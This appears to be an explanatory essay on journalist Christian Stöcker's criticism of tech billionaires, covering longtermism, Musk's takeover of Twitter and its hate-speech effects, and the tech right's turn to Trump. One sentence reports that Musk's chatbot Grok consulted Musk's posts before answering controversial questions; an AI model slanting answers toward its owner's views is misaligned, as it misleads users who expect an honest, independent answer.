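# Christian Stöcker on the political power of tech billionaires

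## Stöcker's column and his 2021 question about longtermism

Christian Stöcker (born 1973) is a German cognitive psychologist, journalist and professor of digital communication in Hamburg. He writes *Der Rationalist* ("The Rationalist"), a weekly column on the website of the news magazine DER SPIEGEL. He has criticised the political power of American technology billionaires in the column and in interviews since 2021, and many others now criticise it too. *Attack of the Tech Billionaires* (Peters and Vogel, 2026) traces networks around Peter Thiel and Elon Musk that strengthen far-right parties in the European Union. In *Die »Tech-Bros« wollen allein regieren* (2026), the legal scholar Katharina Pistor likens the rule of a small technology elite to colonialism.

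Stöcker came to the subject through moral philosophy. He devoted his column of 7 November 2021 to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority, and asked what very rich people see in it.

### From risk perception to a weekly column

Stöcker earned his doctorate at the University of Würzburg, according to The New Institute's *Christian Stöcker*, and reframe[Tech]'s *Christian Stöcker* gives the year as 2003. He joined SPIEGEL ONLINE in 2005 and ran its internet desk, Netzwelt, from 2011. In 2016 he moved to the Hamburg University of Applied Sciences (HAW Hamburg), where he trains journalists and studies disinformation. For instance, *#Biolabs* (Ziock, Stegers and Stöcker, 2025) traces a Russian disinformation campaign from the invasion of Ukraine through German-language social media and into the German parliament.

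Stöcker recalled in a podcast with Katja Diehl, *SheDrivesMobility 44*, that when he told his editors he was leaving for the university, they were annoyed and said he would at least have to write a column. He had already written several pieces about misjudged risks, such as people fearing terrorists but not cancer, and the column's title grew out of those. The idea was to take a current debate and check it against what the evidence supports. He also told Diehl about a kind of test question he likes. If lilies on a pond double every day and cover the whole pond on day 48, when do they cover half of it? The answer is day 47, and about half of the more than 44,000 people who have taken the test get it wrong. Longtermism is also a theory about which dangers people misjudge, so it fell within his field.

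Stöcker makes his case against the technology billionaires in his columns and interviews. His books from these years have other subjects. *Das Experiment sind wir* (2020) is about humanity's trouble with exponential change in computing, genetics and the climate. Stöcker described *Männer, die die Welt verbrennen* ("Men who burn the world", 2024) as an angry book about fossil-fuel disinformation in a podcast, ZEVEDI's *Information und Desinformation* (2024).

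Three names recur in that case and in the German debate around it.

Elon Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, whose stock-market flotation made him the world's first trillionaire, according to NachDenkSeiten's *Elon Musk ist nun Billionär* (2026). He also controls the AI company xAI and the platform X, which he bought as Twitter in 2022. Stöcker complained to ZEVEDI that elected German politicians should not be producing content for a platform where Musk chats with Björn Höcke, a leading figure in the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD).

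Peter Thiel, who was born in Germany and raised in the United States, co-founded the payment service PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, and was the first outside investor in Facebook. The German publisher Axel Springer has given him its award. In *Peter Thiel und die Weltmacht Silicon Valley*, Miller-Aichholz (2026) argues that the beliefs of people like him stopped being a private matter long ago because they shape business and politics.

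Marc Andreessen co-founded the browser company Netscape and then the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which finances technology start-ups. German critics are as interested in his ideas as in his money. In *Das Netzwerk hinter den Tech-Bros*, the blogger Stefan Pfeiffer (2026) places him with Thiel and Musk in a network of people who consider democracy and equality outdated, and says this network reaches into German politics.

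### The column of 7 November 2021

The full headline of Stöcker (2021), *Einflussreiche Philosophie im Silicon Valley*, includes the question of whether longtermism is the rescue or a danger. Two other writers have passed on parts of his answer. frank r did so in *frank r's shortform*, a post on the forum of effective altruism, the movement longtermism grew out of. Effective altruists try to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. The poster believed that no major German news outlet had mentioned longtermism before. Julian Müller, a doctoral student in theology at Tübingen, quotes the column's central question word for word in *KI wird uns alle umbringen!*

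Stöcker agrees with the longtermists that short-term thinking is a big problem in society, which is unsurprising given how often he writes about the climate. He therefore shares their view that the future matters and disagrees with them on other grounds.

He thinks they are defending what they call "das Potenzial der Menschheit" (the potential of humanity), a phrase he puts in quotation marks. It is a technical term, and the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. A disaster meets that definition if it kills everyone or leaves survivors who can never rebuild, but not if it kills hundreds of millions and civilisation recovers.

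This reasoning gives climate change a lower priority, and Stöcker objects that longtermism neglects it. He cites an Aeon essay, then only weeks old, by Phil Torres, a former longtermist who now publishes as Émile P. Torres. A MetaFilter thread of 24 October, *mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life* (2021), quotes Torres calling longtermism "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today". Torres complains that, from longtermism's cosmic vantage point, even a climate catastrophe that killed three quarters of humanity would be a blip, like a toe stubbed at the age of two to a ninety-year-old looking back.

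Stöcker then asks whether longtermism's ultra-rich funders like it above all because it seems to be "eine gute Ausrede" (a good excuse) for not having to deal with the suffering and existential dangers of the present, so that they can attend to their own hobbies instead. After all, he adds with some sarcasm, nothing less than the potential of humanity is at stake.

Stöcker's wording is tentative. He asks a question, qualifies it with "seems", and names nobody. Müller applies the question to Musk, as a patron of the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre where much longtermist thinking began. Müller also inserts into the quotation, in brackets, his own remark about the funders' entanglements and complicity. Stöcker's suspicion is milder. He wonders whether rich people have found a flattering reason to do what they wanted to do anyway.

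### How the arithmetic could supply an excuse

Longtermism has the respectable reasoning that an excuse of this kind needs. Its advocates compare actions by expected value, multiplying the worth of an outcome by the probability that an action brings it about.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A donor has a million euros. A clinic could use the money to save 200 lives for certain. A research group could use it to lower the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. Suppose that ten trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. Then the research saves, in expectation,

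10¹³ lives × 10⁻⁹ = 10,000 lives,

which is fifty times what the clinic achieves. People alive today make up about eight of those ten thousand. The rest do not exist yet.

The same calculation explains how effective altruists treat climate change. If a disaster kills a billion people and humanity then recovers, the loss is 10⁹ lives, one ten-thousandth of the loss from extinction. According to heise online's *Missing Link*, effective altruists don't count climate change as an existential threat because it is unlikely to wipe out humanity.

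Ten trillion is modest by the standards of the literature. In *Astronomische Verschwendung* (the German version of his essay "Astronomical Waste"), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates that every century of delay in colonising our supercluster of galaxies loses the potential for about 10³⁸ human lives. With a number that large, the formula's result will exceed the clinic's for almost any probability, however small.

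The comparison depends on a tiny probability that nobody knows how to measure. If it is one in a trillion rather than one in a billion, the research saves ten lives in expectation while the clinic saves two hundred. A donor who loves rockets can therefore choose, in good faith, a probability that favors rockets, and no one can show that he is wrong. That seems to me the strongest justification for Stöcker's word "excuse".

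, and it requires no bad faith on anyone's part.

### The longtermists' reply

The best-known longtermist answer appeared the following year in William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, which argues that people's moral worth depends no more on when they live than on where they live. This principle doesn't permit anyone to ignore people alive today, since it counts a child today as much as one born in the year 3000. MacAskill also lists climate change among the grave risks to future generations, alongside AI and engineered pandemics, and treats the switch to clean energy as a model case of longtermist action.

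A longtermist can add that, under the theory, billionaires should fund whatever does the most good over the long run. Spending on a hobby is justified only if it does more good than any other use of the money. On this view, a man who neglects the poor to pursue rocketry as a hobby has misused longtermism.

This works well against the charge that longtermists consider present people worthless. It works less well when a donor has to divide a limited budget, because trillions of future people can outweigh those alive today even if everyone counts equally. In an essay for global dis:connect, Roland Wenzlhuemer quotes Bostrom's 2013 conclusion that if reducing existential risk achieves vastly more expected good than the alternatives, "we would do well to focus on this most efficient philanthropy". Wenzlhuemer objects that this reasoning means looking past the child who will die tonight of a preventable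 disease.

Müller gives a harsher example, the philosopher Nicholas Beckstead's 2013 dissertation. Beckstead thought that, other things being equal, saving a life in a rich country probably has larger knock-on effects than saving one in a poor country, because rich countries innovate more. Müller's accusation that Beckstead would be willing to let a child from the global South drown overstates this, but the conclusion is uncomfortable and follows from the method.

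So the reply holds if longtermism is one key priority among several, but it weakens as the share of the budget spent on the future approaches 100%. Stöcker (2023) returned to the subject on New Year's Day in *Bücher über die Zukunft*, a column about MacAskill's book and a book by the journalist Ulrike Herrmann. According to the headline, which gives no reasons, both visions are wrong.

### Does the idea move billionaires, or does it suit them?

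Many critics assume that longtermism motivates the tech billionaires. Esther Menhard's *„An odd and peculiar ideology“* introduces it as the central school of thought of Musk and of Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype. In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, published in Current Affairs in 2021, months before the Aeon essay, Torres first considers whether self-interest explains Tallinn's remarks about the climate, since the super-rich will suffer least from climate change, Thiel has his retreat in New Zealand and Musk wants to move to Mars. Torres then settles on a "deeper reason", longtermist belief. Stöcker, who borrowed from Torres on the climate, leans towards self-interest as the motive.

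In Musk's case the dates favour Stöcker. Musk founded SpaceX in 2002, a year before Bostrom published "Astronomical Waste" and some fifteen years before the word "longtermism" came into use. When MacAskill's book appeared in 2022, Musk recommended it as "a close match for my philosophy", an endorsement that Alice Crary also notes in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*. His wording is consistent with having formed his plans before he read the book. *What We Owe the Past* recounts that MacAskill texted Musk in March 2022, after Musk had posted about buying Twitter. That MacAskill approached Musk is further, though weak, evidence for Stöcker's view.

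Some evidence does suggest that Musk believes the argument. He funded research on the risks of AI, and a news agency report in the Taipei Times (2023) says that he signed an open letter warning that AI could make humanity extinct. But the report adds that signatories like him stood to gain from such warnings. A gift that is small relative to the donor's fortune is also weak evidence of conviction. Better evidence would be an expensive decision that Musk would not have made without the argument, but the column does not give an example.

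The link to longtermism is even weaker for Thiel and Andreessen. The Taipei Times bases it on their investments in life-extension companies and other pet projects, but someone can want to live much longer without considering future generations. Andreessen seems more like an opponent of longtermism, since his 2023 manifesto lists "existential risk" among the slogans of a campaign against technology. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* criticises Torres for grouping Andreessen into one ideology with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to halt the AI development that Andreessen wants to speed up.

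It is easier to defend the more modest claim that longtermism is useful to such people whether or not they believe it. Dave Karpf, in *Against Jackpot-Longtermism*, says that Musk and Thiel use longtermists as "intellectual cover". Crary (2026), in *Doing good in an age of big tech and declining democracy*, quotes Musk as saying of his own companies, "They are philanthropy." If building rockets and AI already counts as charity, a billionaire can say he owes the present nothing further, whether or not he has read longterm

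ists such as Bostrom.

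## Musk's purchase of Twitter, 2022 to 2024

In his 2021 column, Stöcker asked what very rich people see in longtermism but named none of them. A year later, he criticised one of them, Elon Musk, on a matter closer to his own field. Musk had bought Twitter, the short-message network where politicians and journalists in many countries met and argued.

Musk and Twitter's board agreed on the sale in April 2022. According to Social Media Watchblog's *10 Dinge, die du über Twitter und Elon Musk wissen solltest*, Musk would pay $54.20 a share, about $44 billion in all, and then take the company off the stock exchange. He then tried to back out, Twitter sued him, and the sale went through on 27 October. Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025) recount in *X under Musk's leadership* that most of the workforce soon resigned or was dismissed. Many of those who left had worked on content moderation, which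 involves removing posts or limiting their reach.

Stöcker gave his diagnosis a few weeks later in an interview with his university, HAW Hamburg's *Elon Musk has damaged more than he's fixed*.

### What set this owner apart

The interviewers began with an obvious objection. A few rich owners have always controlled the media, so why the fuss about this one?

Stöcker answered that Musk takes sides in elections. Shortly before the US congressional elections of November 2022, Musk recommended voting Republican. According to Stöcker, no founder of a social network or search engine had ever endorsed a party in this way. Musk had also mocked Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, with a Hitler meme.

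Musk's recommendation to vote Republican is documented. He gave the fairly mild reason that a Republican Congress would keep power divided while a Democrat was in the White House. The nearest precedent is probably Peter Thiel, who backed Trump in 2016 while on Facebook's board. Thiel had neither founded nor run Facebook, so Stöcker's claim holds as he worded it. Musk's later support for Trump and the AfD went much further than the recommendation.

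Stöcker next argued that Twitter, as a private company, had escaped the oversight that listed companies face. This is true, but it sets Musk apart from his peers less than it seems to. Facebook's parent company, Meta, is listed, and Mark Zuckerberg still holds most of the votes. Being listed didn't protect Twitter from Musk either, since its board accepted his offer on behalf of the shareholders. The public did lose information, because a private company doesn't have to publish quarterly accounts.

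His last reason was that the newsroom in a functioning media company is independent of the owner and the business side. He cited the Washington Post, which had not become "an advertising leaflet for Amazon" after Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, bought it.

Twitter never had a newsroom, and its closest equivalents are the moderators and the engineers who maintain the ranking algorithm, which decides which posts a user sees and in what order. If Stöcker's standard applies to them, Musk should have let them do their jobs, but he repeatedly made moderation decisions himself. In November 2022 he restored Donald Trump's account after 51.8% of some 15 million participants in a user poll voted in favour, according to Verfassungsblog's *Nein, Elon Musk, so geht Plattformdemokratie nicht* (2022). A month later he suspended journalists who had criticised him, in a dispute over an account that published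 the movements of his private jet. Musk presented himself as a victim of doxxing, the malicious publication of personal details. Ballweber (2022), in *A Slap in the Face*, called this arbitrary and an insult to real victims. Musk let most of the journalists back within days, after another poll.

Musk's influence later reached the platform's chatbot, Grok. Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon's Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) reports that the AI researcher Simon Willison discovered that Grok was looking up Musk's posts before answering controversial questions.

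### The Washington Post after 2022

Later events weakened Stöcker's counter-example. In October 2024, less than two weeks before the presidential election, the Post announced that it would endorse no candidate. Its opinion staff had drafted an endorsement of Kamala Harris, but Bezos stopped it. He argued that endorsements only make readers think a newspaper is biased. In February 2025 he announced that the opinion pages would defend "personal liberties" and free markets, and the opinion editor resigned. In IWM's *Tech Bros and Total Information Awareness*, Misha Glenny, who heads the Vienna research institute, counts the change to the opinion pages among the ways Bezos courted Trump.

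In Bezos's defence, both interventions concerned opinion, where American newspaper owners have traditionally had more say than in news reporting. A newspaper that argues for free markets is also very different from an advertising leaflet. Even so, Bezos overruled his journalists on a political question just before an election, which Stöcker had said does not happen in a functioning media company.

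If the independence of the Post's opinion pages lasted only as long as Bezos wished, it was never a safeguard, and Musk differs from Bezos in degree and temperament. This weakens Stöcker's claim that Musk was a special case but strengthens the worry about billionaires owning the places where people argue about politics.

### Staff, advertisers and blue check marks

Stöcker was asked whether Musk was destroying Twitter or changing it for the better. He declined to predict the outcome but said that "so far" Musk had damaged more than he had fixed. Musk had dismissed thousands of employees and then had to ask some to return because the platform could not run without them. Several thousand freelancers, many of them reportedly moderators, lost their work overnight. Managers resigned and large advertisers left.

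Musk himself said in 2023 that advertising sales had fallen by 60%, according to The Connector's *Is it Finally Time to Quit Twitter/X?*, though he blamed pressure from the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that fights antisemitism. Twitter's finances were already weak before he bought it. *Free speech, Twitter and Elon Musk*, a commentary from the free-market foundation ECAEF, points out that the company had made a profit in only two years, 2018 and 2019, and that its advertising income seemed to be fading before Musk arrived.

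Stöcker's list also includes Musk's sale of blue check marks. Twitter had introduced the mark in 2009 to protect public figures, companies and their audiences from impostors. Fewer than 500,000 accounts had one when Musk took over. In November 2022 he began to sell it. Buyers had to enter a means of payment, but nobody checked who they were. Impostors promptly bought marks for accounts in the names of well-known companies. The most famous of them posed as the drug maker Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was now free. Twitter stopped the sale, introduced a grey mark for accounts it had verified, and then withdrew that too.

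Users had learned over thirteen years that a blue mark meant a checked identity. Musk kept the mark but ended the check, so an impostor could pay a few dollars for a symbol that users trusted because of the old system. Stöcker said that false reports from such accounts had made the shares of at least two American companies plummet, costing billions. This is the weakest part of his account, though the case against selling the marks doesn't depend on it. Share prices move for many reasons, and to blame a fake post one would have to compare Eli Lilly's shares with those of other drug makers on the same day, which Stöcker does not do.

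Musk argued that paid marks would drive out fake accounts. To look for that effect, Hickey and colleagues searched for groups of accounts that behaved suspiciously alike, for instance by posting the same hashtags in the same order. These accounts did not post significantly less after the purchase. The researchers also ran a bot-detection program on 100 random accounts from before the purchase and 100 from after it. The later accounts looked more like bots, but the difference was no longer significant when very active accounts were given more weight. Posts promoting cryptocurrencies, a common subject of spam, had been declining but began to increase. The samples are small and the data end in June 2023, but nothing in them suggests that Musk was reducing bot activity.

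### Hate speech before and after the purchase

Stöcker also said that hate speech measurably increased right after the takeover. *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023), an early study by several of the same researchers, supports this claim. It tracked users who had posted something hateful in October or November 2022. The proportion of hate speech in their posts quadrupled immediately after the purchase, then settled above its earlier level. However, the study covered a short period and only people already inclined to post hate speech.

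The 2025 study covers a much longer period, from January 2022 to 9 June 2023, around when Musk stepped down as chief executive. Hickey and colleagues collected English-language posts from random five-minute windows and kept those that contained a term from a list of slurs. They then applied Google's Perspective, a program that estimates how toxic a text is, and discarded posts that scored low on toxicity or high on sexual content. Of 100 remaining posts checked by hand, 91 were hateful, compared with 44 before the filter. For comparison, they gathered posts containing the everyday words "thing", "any" and "tell".

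| Estimated weekly average | Before the purchase | After the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 2,179 | 3,246 |
| Posts with a homophobic slur | 1,310 | 1,737 |
| Posts with a racist slur | 579 | 822 |
| Posts with a transphobic slur | 115 | 418 |
| Likes on hateful posts | 4,158 | 7,066 |
| Posts in the comparison sample | 17.0 million | 18.4 million |

Hateful posts increased by about 50%, while ordinary posts increased by only 8%. The worst week was in April 2023, when a beer advertisement with a transgender influencer caused an uproar in the United States. Without that week, the increase in hateful posts is still 44%.

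A few thousand posts are a small share of 18 million, as a defender of Musk could point out, but the method catches only open slurs in English. It misses coded language and posts in other languages, including German, and less than a third of the posts on the platform are in English.

Twitter promised, under the slogan "freedom of speech, not freedom of reach", to leave more hateful posts online but show them to fewer people. If that had worked, one would expect the average hateful post to get fewer likes. Instead, the average rose slightly, from 2.4 to 2.7, a difference on the border of statistical significance. Likes are an imperfect substitute for view counts, which Hickey and colleagues could not obtain from before the purchase.

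The increase began shortly before Musk took over, so his first decisions as owner can't have started it. Hickey and colleagues suspect that users expected him to be lenient and behaved accordingly. They add that the congressional elections may have contributed, but they make no causal claim. At the end of 2022, Kopps and Katzenbach found in *Turning back time for content moderation* (2022) that Twitter's written content rules had not changed, even though Musk was publicly questioning them. In April 2023, the company deleted protections for transgender people from its hateful conduct policy.

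Stöcker was right about the increase, which lasted well beyond the weeks he could observe. He also suspected that Musk would make extreme positions more acceptable in the name of free speech. These data are consistent with that suspicion but don't prove it.

### The case for the purchase

Before Musk took over, the Internet Governance Project, a group of researchers who study internet policy, welcomed the deal as a "refreshing and overdue challenge to current orthodoxy". For years, they wrote, Republicans had complained of censorship by platforms, and their opponents had replied that private companies may publish or suppress whatever they like. Now some of those opponents were appalled that Musk could do so. Twitter's earlier managers had held the same power, and so did Zuckerberg. To the researchers, the difference was the politics of the person in charge, and fights over moderation were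 largely partisan.

They could cite a good example from October 2020, three weeks before the presidential election, when Twitter blocked links to a New York Post story about Joe Biden's son Hunter. Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, later called the blocking a mistake.

*Elon Musk's Takeover Will Not Destroy Twitter or Democracy*, published in the libertarian American magazine Reason, argues that critics overrate Twitter, which is far smaller than Facebook, YouTube or TikTok and seems important mainly because journalists and politicians like it. The magazine advised Musk to let users set their own filters. This answers Stöcker better than praise for Musk's principles does, because it would reduce the power of whoever owns the platform. But Musk kept deciding prominent cases himself, and by December he was suspending some of his critics, although Reason had quoted his hope that even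 the worst of them would stay on Twitter.

The charge of a double standard is strong, because anyone who defended Twitter's right to ban Trump has trouble denying Musk's right to bring him back. It is weaker against Stöcker, who objected to an owner campaigning and intervening in person. Jacob Mchangama, the founder of The Future of Free Speech, thought it right that people would soon be able to say anything on Twitter again, but dangerous that one man had taken over such an influential platform alone.

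The Internet Governance Project also predicted that a Twitter with different rules would at best improve matters and at worst change little, because it saw the real threat to democracy in large platforms all having the same rules. The figures on hate speech suggest that this worst case was too optimistic. The argument about variety has fared somewhat better, since users who disliked the new Twitter moved to Mastodon, Threads and Bluesky and have more choice than they had in 2021. But the variety among the largest platforms didn't last. IWM's rector complains that Zuckerberg effectively scrapped Facebook's own system of moderation after Trump's election victory in 2024.

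### Bankruptcy, xAI and SpaceX

Stöcker thought it "not completely unlikely" that Musk would bankrupt Twitter if things continued as they were. The company, which Musk renamed X in 2023, did not go bankrupt. Musk's AI company xAI acquired it in March 2025, according to The AI Track's *SpaceX and xAI Merge in Deal Valuing Company at Over $1 Trillion*. Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reports that his rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, in a deal valuing xAI at $250 billion. SpaceX went public in June, in what Popa's *SpaceX rings the bell on its record Nasdaq debut* (2026) calls the largest stock-market flotation ever.

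The remark was therefore wrong as a forecast, even allowing for the double negative and the "if", but it holds up better as a judgement of the business. At the time of the merger, xAI and X together had billions of dollars in debt and little revenue, much of it from Musk's other companies, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026). The division that contains both took in $818 million in the first quarter of 2026. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) compares this with Twitter's last quarter before Musk, when Twitter alone took in about 50% more. The division lost $6.4 billion in 2025, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*, but that includes the high cost of developing AI, so the loss can't be blamed on X alone.

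Musk could move X into one of his other companies, and then that company into a richer one, whereas an ordinary owner with falling revenue and heavy debts would have had to win back advertisers or sell. In Verfassungsblog's *Musk, Techbrocracy, and Free Speech* (2025), a legal commentator admits a similar miscalculation, having argued in 2022 that Twitter could not simply drop its commitments against disinformation because consumers have an interest in a well-moderated platform. The platform became a "bot-ridden cesspool" despite that interest.

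X now belongs to a listed company again, so the public has regained some information. The revenue figures above, for example, come from SpaceX's prospectus. But Musk is chief executive and chairman, and special shares give him 85% of the votes, as Fortune (2026) reports. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes SpaceX telling investors that he will be able to decide the election of all its directors. Those directors can hardly provide the oversight Stöcker had in mind.

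X has remained important despite its lower revenue. In October 2026 two prominent American technology writers, Casey Newton and John Gruber, returned to it. Fehrensen (2026) writes in *Rückkehr zu X* that they did so because the people who matter in AI and technology had stayed there, and anyone who wanted a say in those subjects could not avoid Musk's platform. He concludes that individual boycotts do not break a platform's monopoly and mostly reduce the boycotters' own relevance.

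## The tech right's alliance with Trump, 2023 to 2025

In 2022 Musk helped the Republicans with a post. In the 2024 election he spent at least $288 million, according to Time's *American Broligarchy*, and his political action committee took over work that campaigns normally do themselves, such as knocking on doors and getting supporters to the polls. By then he belonged to the tech right, the investors and founders in US technology who support right-wing politics. Thiel had belonged to it for years. Andreessen endorsed Hillary Clinton in 2016 but publicly backed Trump in July 2024.

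Critics disagree about why tech billionaires allied with Trump. Some think these men want to get rid of democracy and thought Trump would help. Others point to their contracts, taxes and investments, or think they were retaliating against the regulators, journalists and employees who had begun to criticise them. All of these motives may have played a part, but they would lead to different behaviour. Men acting from conviction should keep supporting Trump even if they lose money by it, while those who joined for business reasons should leave when the terms turn bad. Those driven by resentment may be content with policies that hurt their critics and bring them no benefit.

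### Stöcker's long history of the alliance

In October 2023 Stöcker was still writing about Musk as a carmaker. In the headline of Stöcker (2023), *Tesla Cybertruck*, he concedes that even a stupid car can be useful. At an event in Hamburg in March 2026, he and the radio journalist Christine Watty traced Silicon Valley's thinking from the counterculture of the 1960s to its present alliance with the right.

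*Silicon Valley schreibt Geschichte*, the summary by the organiser, Körber-Stiftung, describes an "elective affinity" between libertarian beliefs, technological idealism and military-industrial support. It also raises the question of how technological freedom and "libertarian authoritarianism" became hard to tell apart. Because the foundation wrote the summary, it is a better guide to Stöcker's subject than to his conclusions. It places him closest to those who explain the alliance by conviction, though public money played a part from the start.

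A belief in doing without government grew up in Silicon Valley, which the government had helped to pay for. The American military funded much of the early work on computer networks and bought many of the first microchips. Around the same time, Stewart Brand's *Whole Earth Catalog* was telling hippies that people with good tools could manage without large institutions. The technology critic Paris Marx doubts that the Valley ever had a sudden change of heart, as the title of Nguyen's interview with Marx, *The false narrative of a good Silicon Valley*, suggests.

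However, these ideas were already around in 2008, when much of Silicon Valley was enthusiastic about Barack Obama. They may explain why technology investors could feel comfortable on the right, but something else must explain why several of them moved there in the early 2020s.

### Andreessen's broken deal

Andreessen (2023) published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on 16 October 2023, nine months before he endorsed Trump. In it, he credits technology and free markets with nearly all human progress. He argues that slowing down AI will cause deaths that AI would have prevented, and calls such deaths a form of murder. He also lists his enemies, which he says are bad ideas, not bad people. One of them is "trust and safety", the industry's name for content moderation departments, whose staff Musk had just cut at Twitter. VentureBeat called the text a sharp rebuke of people who worry about the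 effects of rapid technological change.

Andreessen's manifesto is more politically mixed than its reputation suggests. He writes that techno-optimists can be left-wing or right-wing, and he counts authoritarianism among the enemies. His list of "patron saints" includes the pacifist philosopher Bertrand Russell, but also Nick Land, a theorist of the anti-democratic "Dark Enlightenment", and Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Futurist poet who co-wrote the Italian Fascist manifesto of 1919. It also includes Stewart Brand, which fits the history that Stöcker and Watty tell. But the list has more than fifty names and isn't a political programme, and a reader could find a liberal tradition in it almost as easily as a fascist one.

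In January 2025, Andreessen explained his turn to Trump in an interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat. He described an earlier arrangement he called "the Deal", in which a founder got rich, supported Democrats and liberal causes, eventually gave most of the money away, and was admired for it. He said the Deal fell apart during the 2010s, when young employees turned on their companies, the press became hostile, and even philanthropy aroused suspicion. Then, by his account, the Biden administration went after cryptocurrencies and AI.

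In an earlier interview with the journalist Bari Weiss, he said that officials at meetings in Washington in May 2024 had told him not to bother financing AI start-ups, because the government would work with two or three large companies and shield them from competition. He also said the last straw was Biden's plan to tax unrealised gains, which are increases in the value of assets that the owner has not yet sold.

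Some of the reasons were financial. Shares in a successful start-up can rise for ten years before anyone sells them, so under Biden's proposed tax on unrealized gains, a founder worth $200 million on paper could owe tax without having the cash. The tax would have applied only to people with more than $100 million, but venture capitalists hope the founders they back will become that rich. Andreessen's firm had also raised billions for cryptocurrency investments while the US financial regulator was suing companies in that business.

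Andreessen's account of AI is harder to believe as a description of policy. Biden's order of October 2023 required developers to report safety tests for models above a certain size, which no model on the market had reached at the time, and it did not limit the number of companies. An official may well have said what Andreessen remembers, but the administration did not carry it out.

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. The regulator soon dropped its case against Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange in which Andreessen's firm had invested. Sriram Krishnan, one of the firm's partners, became a White House adviser on AI.

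But Andreessen spends much of his account complaining about employees and journalists, which suggests that he cared about more than returns. Adrian Daub, a professor at Stanford, centres his explanation on this grievance in Straight White American Jesus' *The Sunday Interview* (2026). In his view, a small class of billionaires became radical in a backlash against social pressure after the pandemic and against being held to account by the MeToo movement. He denies that the tech world as a whole moved to the right. Andreessen and Daub describe much the same events, and differ mainly over whether the employees were justified.

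The setting also fits Daub's account. Private group chats that began early in the pandemic were the most important place in which the "stunning realignment" towards Trump took shape, according to a press report that the German blogger mspr0 quotes in *Gast mit Meinung*. The chats included at least one opponent, the Democratic billionaire Mark Cuban, who argued about affirmative action with Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir. Still, daily conversation among a few dozen very rich people explains a sudden turn better than sixty years of Californian ideas do.

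### Thiel's retreat from democracy

Much of the case for anti-democratic conviction rests on one sentence from an essay Thiel wrote in 2009 for the libertarian Cato Institute: "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." *He Hates Democracy and Wants To Cheat Death* (Silverman, 2024), a portrait of Thiel, quotes it. Thiel was writing after the bank rescues of 2008 and had concluded that voters would always choose more government. He named welfare recipients and women as groups that libertarians find hard to win over. After protests, he added that he did not want to take the vote away from anyone but had little hope that voting would improve things.

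In his 2009 essay, Thiel hoped that people who wanted to be free could escape politics altogether, on the internet, in space or in floating settlements on the ocean. The essay is hostile to democracy, and his critics are right to keep quoting it. But it is less useful as evidence of a plan to take over the American government, because Thiel was advising his readers to leave politics.

Thiel put $15 million behind JD Vance's 2022 Senate campaign (Munn, 2025, *Libertarian tech titan Peter Thiel helped make JD Vance*). Vance had worked for Thiel's investment firm Mithril Capital, and he has called a talk Thiel gave at Yale the most significant moment of his time at law school there. Thiel also introduced him to Trump. Vance became vice-president in January 2025.

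This looks like a long plan only in hindsight. In the same year, Thiel spent a similar amount on Blake Masters, another former employee, who lost in Arizona. He gave nothing to Trump's campaign in 2024. He had told The Atlantic in 2023 that Trump's first term was crazier and more dangerous than he had expected. The Financial Times' *Trump's tech bros* calls Thiel's relationship with the Trump camp complicated and leaves open what, if anything, he wants from the president.

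Mike Brock, a former technology manager, sees Trump as a vehicle for Musk and Thiel, who he believes want to replace accountable government with a "techno-monarchy". Pistor likewise thinks that a small elite, in which she includes Zuckerberg, wants to take the place of the state. Thiel may well hold such views, but if he had seen Trump as his vehicle, as Brock suggests, he would probably have helped fund Trump's campaign.

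In September 2025 Thiel gave a series of lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the deceiver who in Christian tradition appears before the end of the world. Cesarale and Pasquinelli (2026) recount in *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* that the lectures were held behind closed doors and phones were forbidden, but recordings reached the newspapers. Thiel suggested that a modern Antichrist would talk constantly about nuclear war, the climate and AI. Frightened people would then give him a world government in return for safety, and he would use it to stop science. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, describes this Antichrist as a regulator of technology and climate. Thiel thus believes that warnings about existential risk, which longtermists treat as a reason to act, lead to tyranny.

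In *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, Lonsdale defends Thiel, his friend of almost twenty-five years. He admits that an audience could be forgiven for ignoring a random person, or even an average investor, who took up the subject. But he thinks that Thiel has earned more patience and that old models can help people think about new problems.

That request is fair, because a model can be useful without being literally true, and it is not foolish to fear a world government that nobody can vote out or escape. That fear is also democratic, which does not fit the picture of Thiel as simply an enemy of democracy. But if the Antichrist is a model of how someone might gain total control, it has to apply to companies as well as regulators. Such a person would want to connect everything that governments know about their citizens, and Palantir sells governments software for combining their data.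 When Douthat raised a similar worry with Thiel in June 2025, Thiel replied that he did not think he was doing that. Lonsdale helped to found Palantir, so he is not a neutral judge.

### Musk, DOGE and the AfD

Musk's $288 million was an enormous sum for American politics and a small one for him. Fortune (2024) put his fortune at about $440 billion that December. He had therefore spent

288 million ÷ 440 billion ≈ 0.07%

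of it, as if someone with $100,000 had given $65. The amount says a lot about American election law and rather little about how strongly Musk felt. Time traces donations on this scale to court decisions such as *Citizens United*, the 2010 ruling that freed companies and unions to spend without limit on independent campaigning. Ten donors supplied nearly half of the money raised to support Trump.

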